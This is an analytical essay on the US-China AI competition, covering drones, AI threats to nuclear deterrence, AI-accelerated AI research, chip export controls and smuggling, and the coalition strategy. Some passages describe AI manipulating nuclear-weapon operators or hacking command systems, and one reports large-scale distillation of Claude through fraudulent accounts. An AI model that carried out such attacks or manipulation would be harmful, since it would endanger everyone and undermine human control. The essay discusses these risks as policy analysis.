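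Even a superior weapon is of little use in small numbers. In 1944 Germany had the first jet fighter in regular combat, the Me 262, and built about 1,400 of them by the end of the war. The United States built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944 alone. Today China has most of the advantage in production. It makes most of the world's small commercial drones, builds more than half of new ships by tonnage, and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Ukraine, which said it could make four million drones a year, relied on Chinese parts for many of them. A democratic coalition would narrow this gap, since South Korea and Japan build most of the other ships, but the United States could not close it alone just by having better AI models.

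### Learning to fight with new weapons

Armies often need years to learn what a new weapon is good for, and the army that invented it doesn't always learn fastest. In 1940 France and its allies had about as many tanks as Germany, and some of theirs had thicker armour and bigger guns. But the Germans had put radios in nearly all of their tanks and trained the crews to move quickly and work with aircraft, and France fell in six weeks.

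AI could shorten this step more than earlier technologies did. A pilot's skill takes months to teach and is lost when the pilot dies. If software flies the drones, the army can copy the best version to all of them overnight. An army of machines would depend less on training and more on the quality of its models, so a lead in AI would matter more. But commanders would still have to decide which tasks to trust to the software, and a flaw in it would spread to every drone as fast as an improvement.

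### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Even a country with an army that could beat any other would still be vulnerable to nuclear weapons. Another country can deter it from attacking as long as that country could suffer a nuclear strike and still destroy much of the attacker, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia's leaders to give up what they care about most, because they could threaten to escalate.

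If China's leaders refused the entente coalition's offer because accepting might end their rule, the coalition could not safely use superior drones to force them to accept. The "stick" of military superiority would work against a nuclear power only on less important issues, unless AI also removed that country's nuclear deterrent.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that powerful AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by finding and attacking submarines, manipulating the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hacking the satellites that detect launches. He also suggests that a country might take over others through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He accepts that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

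Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reached a more reassuring conclusion in their Foreign Affairs article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). To avoid nuclear retaliation, an attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, shoot down whatever the rival launched in reply, or disable the systems its leaders use to order a launch.

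The hardest weapons to find are on submarines. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. The ocean is also noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which may pick up the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale expects a country with a large AI lead to build large numbers of radar satellites, add others that search with lasers, and send underwater drones to follow any submarines they find.

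Pimpale's claim that the lasers can detect submarines down to 200 metres seems doubtful. Even in the clearest ocean water, blue-green light fades to roughly a third of its strength every 50 metres. A pulse that went down 200 metres and back would return at about 1/3,000 of its strength, before counting the light that scattered away from the satellite. In murky coastal water, almost nothing would return. Today's underwater drones have little endurance, and a rival could sabotage them near its own coast or lure them away with loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine.

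The United States has held a temporary advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s it was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Even then, it could never have been confident of destroying them all. Winter-Levy cites a technical study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

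**Mobile launchers.** China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks. These look more vulnerable to AI, because the United States collects more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and software can search them all. Most public studies assume that the attacker would then bombard each suspected area with nuclear warheads, so AI that shrank those areas would reduce the number of warheads needed. Drawing on work by Thomas MacDonald, Lalwani writes that the defender could hang netting over roads, build decoys, move launchers under cloud cover or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. Most of these measures are inexpensive, and none requires AI as good as the attacker's.

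An attacker would have to succeed against everything at the same time. Suppose that a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and that the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 110 is

0.99^110 ≈ 0.33.

Something would survive two times out of three, and a single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying everything, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.99 per cent against each target. The calculation assumes that the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others. In reality, one method might work against all the submarines, or one mistake might save them all, and the attacker could not run a full test to find out which.

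**Missile defence.** An attacker might accept a few surviving launchers if it could shoot down their missiles. It would have less than half an hour to intercept warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound among cheap decoys. A defence that stopped 95 per cent of 400 warheads would still let 20 through. Winter-Levy says the United States may spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would need realistic training data, which rivals would try to hide or falsify. Rivals could also deliver a bomb some other way. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

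Pimpale answers by comparing costs. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the attacker would run out first. But that would be a hundredfold reduction, and he forecasts only a tenfold one. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, and the defender would still spend more than the attacker because no interceptor is perfect and each warhead would require several.

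**Command and warning.** Cyberattacks on command systems are the hardest danger to assess. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command posts, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. AI can do little about a bunker, but it could find flaws in software, and OpenAI's models have already taken over a well-protected test network. Winter-Levy considers such attacks the most plausible route, mainly as a way to delay a response while other weapons strike. The attacker would need to keep its access hidden, perhaps for years, and could not test its methods on the real network without seeming to start a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch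 its missiles if its leaders were dead.

Nuclear powers could weaken their own systems by adding AI to them. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, three powers are adding AI quickly without having agreed on what human control means in practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement. An attacker that could fool the machine might therefore mislead the leader as well.

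Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case for at least the next decade. Pimpale's scenario requires a very large fall in costs, several enormous building projects, and a rival that sees the satellites being launched but does too little in response. His best point is that a rival with weak AI might find each countermeasure increasingly expensive compared with the attacker's next move. Lalwani concedes that very fast progress in AI could change the conclusion, because their argument relies on the defender having time to respond.

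AI could make nuclear deterrence more dangerous long before it fails. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A government that feared losing its deterrent might also build more warheads, plan to launch them at the first warning, or attack its rival's AI projects. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and that the race endangers everyone, whoever wins, if AI threatens deterrence.

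### Whether spreading AI matters more than inventing it

Critics of the race often point out that nobody has defined a "lead". A country could have the best model, the most chips, the most users or the most drones, and different countries may be ahead on each. Anthropic lists adoption at home and sales abroad alongside model intelligence, and accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely. China's "AI+" policy aims to do this.

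In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that use matters more than invention for technologies that are useful almost everywhere, such as electricity and computers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. But the United States became the leading economy, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools through its factories. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it made better memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers across more of its economy.

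Ding and Allan Dafoe made a similar argument about war in *Engines of Power* (2023). Electricity changed armed forces slowly, through many uses, and countries with a broad industrial base benefited most. If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of 12 to 24 months will usually end before AI's main military effects arrive.

This does not mean that China would win. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, and that people who judge it by its best laboratories overestimate its strength. He thinks the United States should worry less about staying a few months ahead and more about teaching people to use AI.

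AI may spread faster than electricity did, because companies don't have to rewire a factory to use a chatbot, and AI agents can do some of the work of fitting AI into a business. Armies are slower to adopt it, since they have to check equipment that could kill their own soldiers. The history is a better guide to AI that resembles earlier tools than to Amodei's powerful AI, which could itself do the work of the missing engineers.

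### Whether a small lead could grow

The strongest reply to Ding is that AI, unlike electricity, can be used to improve itself. AI models already write much of the code for their successors. In 2024 Amodei expected this feedback to be weaker than many people thought. In January 2026 he wrote that it was already speeding up Anthropic's work substantially, and that within one or two years a generation of AI might build the next one by itself.

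The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might have helped competitors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

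Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages: better AI does more research work, more work produces more research overall, and more research produces better AI. The second stage is the weak point because experiments also need compute, which AI labour cannot fully replace. METR had not yet seen a compute bottleneck, which Davidson takes as evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Davidson still finds it plausible that a compute shortage will slow progress later.

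Even strong feedback would not necessarily put the leader more months ahead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its progress, and the follower's AI does the same when it reaches that level six months later. In those six months the leader makes a year's progress at its old pace, so the gap in ability doubles. Then the follower speeds up too and continues to reach each level six months after the leader.

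A six-month lead could be decisive for something a model can do immediately, such as breaking into computers. It would help much less with satellites, interceptors or submarines, since a country can't build many of those in that time. The lead itself can grow only if the leader has something the follower can't get merely by waiting, and Anthropic suggests this could be compute. A country with more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers at the same time, find better methods, and so get more out of every chip.

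## Denying rivals chips and copied models

The entente strategy depends on China having much less compute than the United States and its allies. Governments can try to limit China's supply of advanced AI chips because a handful of companies, nearly all of them in democracies, make the machines and parts needed to produce them. But a Chinese lab short of chips can still smuggle or rent them, and it can train its own models on the answers of American models.

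### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip begins as a design. Engineers at Nvidia, AMD, Google and other American companies decide how to arrange tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. Most of their design software comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence.

A factory then prints the design onto a disc of silicon with a lithography machine, which shines light onto a patterned plate and projects a smaller image of the pattern onto the disc. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, mostly use 193-nanometre light for fine work, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

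The factory builds up dozens of layers this way, adding and etching away material between printings. Much of the equipment for those steps comes from the United States and Japan. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

The processor also needs very fast memory beside it, because it has to read a language model's active parameters each time it generates a token. If those parameters take up 100 gigabytes, Nvidia's H200 chip, whose memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second, takes about 21 milliseconds to read them. A single user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. High-bandwidth memory reaches such speeds by stacking memory chips. It comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

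Finally, companies install thousands of chips in a data centre that supplies power and cooling. Many of these companies rent out the chips through the cloud, so a customer in one country can use chips in another.

| Step | Who controls it | Main rule affecting China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Factories must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is restricted |
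| Lithography | Netherlands; Japan also makes DUV machines | No EUV sales; licences for the better DUV machines |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | American rules cover foreign factories that use American technology |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | American licence needed since December 2024 |
| Data centres | United States has the most compute | Licence needed to send advanced chips to China or to Chinese-owned companies anywhere |
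| Cloud rental | United States, with many operators elsewhere | Licence needed to supply chips for large-scale rental to Chinese companies |

The United States can regulate factories in Taiwan and South Korea through its foreign direct product rule. A foreign company that uses American software or machines to make a controlled chip needs an American licence to export it. Washington has less power over chip-making machines that contain little American technology, so it also needs Dutch and Japanese consent to restrict their export. China has leverage over the supply chain too, because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which are used in the magnets and motors of chip-making equipment.

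### American controls since October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes the American rules. They have become stricter over time, with several reversals.

- **October 2022:** BIS began to require licences for sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, as it recounts in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
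- **October 2023:** BIS closed loopholes in that rule, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Nvidia had been selling China the H800, a chip designed to stay just within the first limits.
- **December 2024:** BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment.
- **January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered the trained parameters of some models. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.
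- **April 2025:** The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China. It changed its mind three months later, as Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, explains.
- **November 2025:** After a trade truce with China, BIS suspended for one year a rule extending its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).
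- **January 2026:** BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar or weaker chips, and began to judge each application separately. The change is set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- **November 2026:** A new rule restricted the rental of chips to Chinese companies and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

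### What China may buy

As of December 2026, the H200 is the best Nvidia chip that a company in China can realistically get a licence to buy. It is two generations behind Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin, which has started shipping. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for anything better.

A seller must certify that American customers have enough supply, get the chips tested by an outside laboratory in the United States, and check who will use them, including anyone using them over the internet, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The American government also takes 25 per cent of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who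 said the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

Even so, Nvidia has sold few H200s to China. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that these sales made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so the sales came to less than $1 billion. They were low partly because the Chinese government restricts purchases, which left Nvidia unable to sell all the chips its licences covered. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

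A Chinese company can't avoid the licence by opening a subsidiary abroad. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that the requirement applies to any business with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates.

### Smuggled chips

A typical smuggler sets up a company in a third country, orders servers for a data centre there, and sends them on to China. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

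In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the law.

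Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, now says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. This larger figure covers more than one year, but its reliability is hard to judge without the underlying data.

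Nvidia now plans to require the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips to use a tool that verifies who and where their users are (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*). The programme will cover more than 100,000 chips, while Nvidia probably sells over two million a quarter. It will also do little to stop smugglers, because they can take a server offline.

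### Rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often use the best Nvidia chips legally by renting them abroad. American law controlled where chips went but did much less to control who used them over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese technology companies. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in the region.

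The rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that the seller knows will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

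12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is small for a frontier lab but large enough to be useful. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800 chips, which score about the same, for around two months in the main training of its V3 model in 2024. With 760 chips, the same work would take about five months. The rule adds up the compute in linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them.

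Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond by training models in China and running them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

The rule will be hard to enforce if parts of the government dislike it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually drafts chip rules itself, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, inferred that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House overruled it. Congress is more united. At the Senate hearing, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat both called for keeping advanced chips away from China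 (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

### Older machines and front companies

China has never received an EUV machine, but it bought many DUV machines before the Netherlands began requiring licences for the better ones in 2023. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses them to make chips for Huawei. SMIC exposes the same layer several times with slightly different patterns to print finer details than the light would normally allow.

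Each extra exposure is another chance to ruin the chip. Suppose a chip has 20 fine layers and 99 per cent of chips survive each exposure. If each layer needs one exposure, 82 per cent of the chips work (0.99^20), but if each needs four, only 45 per cent do (0.99^80). Extra exposures also take more machine time per disc, so the factory makes fewer chips in total.

DUV machines need regular servicing and spare parts, which foreign companies still often provide. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to restrict these too.

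Huawei has also obtained chips by deception. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processors that Huawei ordered through other companies. These were enough for about a million of Huawei's 910C AI chips. The United States responded by presuming that advanced chips from unapproved designers are restricted, a rule it tightened this November.

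### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it copies part of the other's ability. A lab sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The lab can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, so that training rewards the better ones. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but American companies forbid customers to build competing models this way.

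In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges mainly targeted skills that make models commercially valuable, such as programming, tool use and reasoning. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

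Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't check this evidence. The three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy because in 2025 it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

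It is also unclear how much the copying helped. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 32 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, that would cost $480,000, very little for an AI company. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 460 times as much text, so the copied answers could not have supplied most of a model's knowledge. They could still have trained it to use that knowledge, because a worked solution to a hard programming task is much more useful for training than ordinary web text. DeepSeek's share would be only 300 million tokens, so copying Claude probably doesn't explain most of its success.

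Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that spares Chinese labs from building their own training data. It wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal and to let AI companies share information about suspicious accounts. Companies can also withhold their best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, since nobody can distil a model they can't query. But customers in friendly countries then can't use the model either, although the entente strategy promises them the benefits of AI.

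### The numbers in Anthropic's 2028 scenarios

*2028*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, describes two futures. In one, the United States has stopped the leaks and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the leaks have continued and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China fills its own data centres partly with American chips, which frees Huawei to sell its chips abroad, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries. Anthropic does not describe a future in which the United States tightens its controls and China catches up anyway.

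The paper relies on three main figures.

Anthropic expects Huawei to produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. These figures match a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations by McGuire, who supports strict export controls. He combined the performance of the chips on each company's roadmap with estimates of how many it would make. By the American government's measure of chip performance, the chip Huawei planned for early 2026 scored lower than its best chip of 2025. Huawei's production is the most uncertain part of the calculation. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, as well as Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips.

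**The compute advantage.** Anthropic, citing an unnamed study, writes that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions, a policy it had not adopted as of May. This figure is lower than the 25-fold gap between Nvidia and Huawei, probably because China can also use foreign chips and chips from other Chinese makers.

**The lead of 12 to 24 months.** This is Anthropic's own judgement, and the paper gives no calculation for it.

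### Converting compute into months

A simple calculation shows whether the second and third figures fit together. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows about four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold, the time needed to grow by a factor of 11 is

ln 11 ÷ ln 4.5 = 2.398 ÷ 1.504 ≈ 1.6 years, or about 19 months.

If China has one eleventh as much compute as the United States and both countries' compute grows at the same rate, China will be able to train a given model about 19 months after the United States. That is near the middle of Anthropic's range.

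The calculation assumes that every unit of compute counts equally, that both countries put the same share of it into their largest training runs, and that China copies nothing. Different assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Lead in months |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Training compute grows 3-fold a year | 26 |
| Chinese chips do half as much useful work for the same rated speed | 25 |
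| One American lab trains with a tenth of its country's compute, one Chinese lab with a third | 10 |
| Copying lets China train an equal model with a third of the compute | 10 |
| Copying lets China train an equal model with a fifth of the compute | 6 |

Training methods matter too. Epoch AI has estimated that they improve so quickly that the compute needed for a given result falls by about two thirds each year. The 19-month answer assumes that Chinese labs discover each improvement 19 months late as well. If they learned of every improvement at once, from published papers or from people changing jobs, their effective compute would grow 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year, and the lag would shrink to

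ln 11 ÷ ln 13.5 ≈ 0.92 years, or 11 months.

An 11-fold advantage in chips could therefore produce a lead of about six months to two years, depending largely on how much Chinese labs copy and how well they concentrate their chips.

### How far ahead the United States is now

In May Anthropic put the American lead over China at "at least several months". In January Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that month that Chinese models might be only months behind. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years, and complained that everyday work used up most of his team's compute.

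These comparisons are imprecise. Labs can tune a model to score well on popular tests, which makes followers look closer to the leaders than they are. American companies have also kept some of their strongest models from the public, so comparing released models can understate their lead.

If the lead is seven months, the first version of the calculation implies an effective compute gap of only 4.5^(7/12) ≈ 2.4 times. Advocates of controls conclude that smuggling, rental and distillation have hidden most of the American advantage, but a sceptic could conclude that an advantage in chips is worth less than the advocates think. The November rule will partly test these explanations. If renting abroad was important to Chinese labs, their models should fall further behind during 2027, unless other leaks grow to replace it.

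### The case for selling

Huang argues that the United States is better off when the world builds its AI on American technology (Alois, 2026, *Jensen Huang Prepared Testimony For Congressional Hearing Today*). If American companies leave China, Huawei gets a large market to itself. It can use the revenue to improve its chips, and Chinese programmers will write their software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei could then sell the chips and software together abroad, as it did with 5G telephone networks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar argument in 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

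Amodei opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both he and Huang have a commercial interest in their positions, in Huang's case because Nvidia wants Chinese customers.

Some evidence suggests that export controls have spurred China's chip industry. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on self-sufficiency years before the controls began in October 2022, notably through its Made in China 2025 programme. This shows that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, but not that it would have tried as hard. Chinese AI companies, for instance, had little reason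 to buy Huawei's chips before the controls.

The Chinese government's restrictions on the H200 are a problem for both sides of the debate over chip exports. If the government limits purchases to protect Huawei, the United States can't keep China dependent on American chips simply by offering to sell them. But a government desperate for compute would presumably buy every chip it could get, so Anthropic may be overstating how much the shortage hurts China. Chinese AI companies seem more eager to buy than their government is. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect.

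Huang's argument also works better for chips than for the machines that make them. Huawei can't make full use of a protected market if SMIC can't produce enough chips to supply it, so the United States could sell H200s and block lithography machines without contradicting itself.

The value of chip controls depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it comes within two years, as Amodei thinks it may, China's current shortage of compute matters more than whether it has an EUV machine in 2030. If it takes 15 years, China will have time to build its own supply chain, and the controls may have sped up that effort.

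### Other objections

**Chinese labs learn to use compute more efficiently when it is scarce.** DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves a great deal of computation. Its engineers also worked around the slower connections between H800 chips. Anthropic replies that better methods multiply compute but can't replace it, and that labs need compute to discover them. DeepSeek also published most of its methods, and when both sides use a method, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same. But if China secretly doubled its efficiency, it would gain ln 2 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 0.46 years, or about five and a half months.

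**Controls cost allied companies revenue.** In May 2025 Huang valued China's AI chip market at $50 billion. That is about 12 per cent of the annual revenue of Nvidia's data-centre business, judging by the $107.6 billion reported for the quarter to October 25. The actual loss is smaller while AI chips are scarce, because other customers buy many of the chips that China can't. ASML has more to lose, since China bought roughly a third of its machines by value in 2024 and 2025. Cloud companies outside China may suffer most from the November rule. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of their business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule was issued. Some of that business was probably in countries that the coalition would like to attract.

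The objection that controls come too late is correct for surveillance of citizens' messages, because China already has capable models, a large number of American chips, and enough compute for the task. The objection is weaker for future frontier models, because a stock of chips soon becomes inadequate. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a cluster large enough for a frontier model today will supply only about a twentieth (1/4.5²) of what such a model needs in two years. A country that can't buy or make new chips at the same pace will fall behind, even if it starts level.

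## Building a coalition and sharing the benefits

Export controls on chips work only if several governments apply them, and some of those countries lose sales by doing so. A coalition therefore has to offer its members something in return, which in the entente strategy is a share in the benefits of AI. Amodei expects the same offer to attract countries with no chip industry.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) adds some details that his first essay left out. Coalition members would share chips and chip-making machines freely and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another, make their safety rules compatible, and spread AI's benefits faster, for example by coordinating how they approve new medicines. Each would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries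 prepared to meet its standards, ideally until every country had joined. Amodei still does not say who would judge whether a country met those standards.

### Who would belong

| Possible member | What it brings | What it would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | A say in the rules that cost ASML its Chinese sales |
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories | Protection from China, and recognition |
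| Japan | Silicon wafers, chemicals and chip-making machines | Secure supplies of minerals and energy |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Permission to keep running its memory factories in China |
| United Kingdom | Intelligence agencies, and AISI's skill in testing models | Early access to frontier models |
| European Union | A market of 450 million people | Less dependence on American technology |
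| India | Engineers and a very large number of users | Compute, and freedom to deal with other powers |
| UAE and Qatar | Money, energy and land for data centres | Advanced chips |

Denying China advanced chips requires the cooperation of only a few governments, mainly those of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which are democracies. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the chip supply chain's value.

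Scaling quickly also takes electricity and money, which the Gulf monarchies have in abundance. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. But the UAE would have trouble meeting Amodei's condition on repression. In 2016 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone, probably the UAE government, had tried to put Israeli spyware on the phone of the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor, whom the UAE later imprisoned. If the coalition excluded the UAE because of its repression, it would lose the country's money and electricity, and Huawei might gain a customer.

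Amodei has faced this choice himself. In a memo that Wired published in July 2025, he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf even though doing so might enrich dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in the company that September.

The coalition could treat the Gulf states as customers, who can buy compute but have no vote on its rules. Fortune (2025) quotes an academic in Singapore who saw an "outer ring" of this kind forming around the first American-led group. The ring then included the UAE, but also the Netherlands, a democracy and home to ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips.

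### What exists already

That group is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its seven founding signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, which Start Magazine says include Germany, the Netherlands, India, the Philippines, the UAE, Qatar, Kazakhstan and the EU. Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate statement. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean mentions several criticisms of the group, including the absence of Canada and Mexico, but concludes that it is still the best vehicle the United States has.

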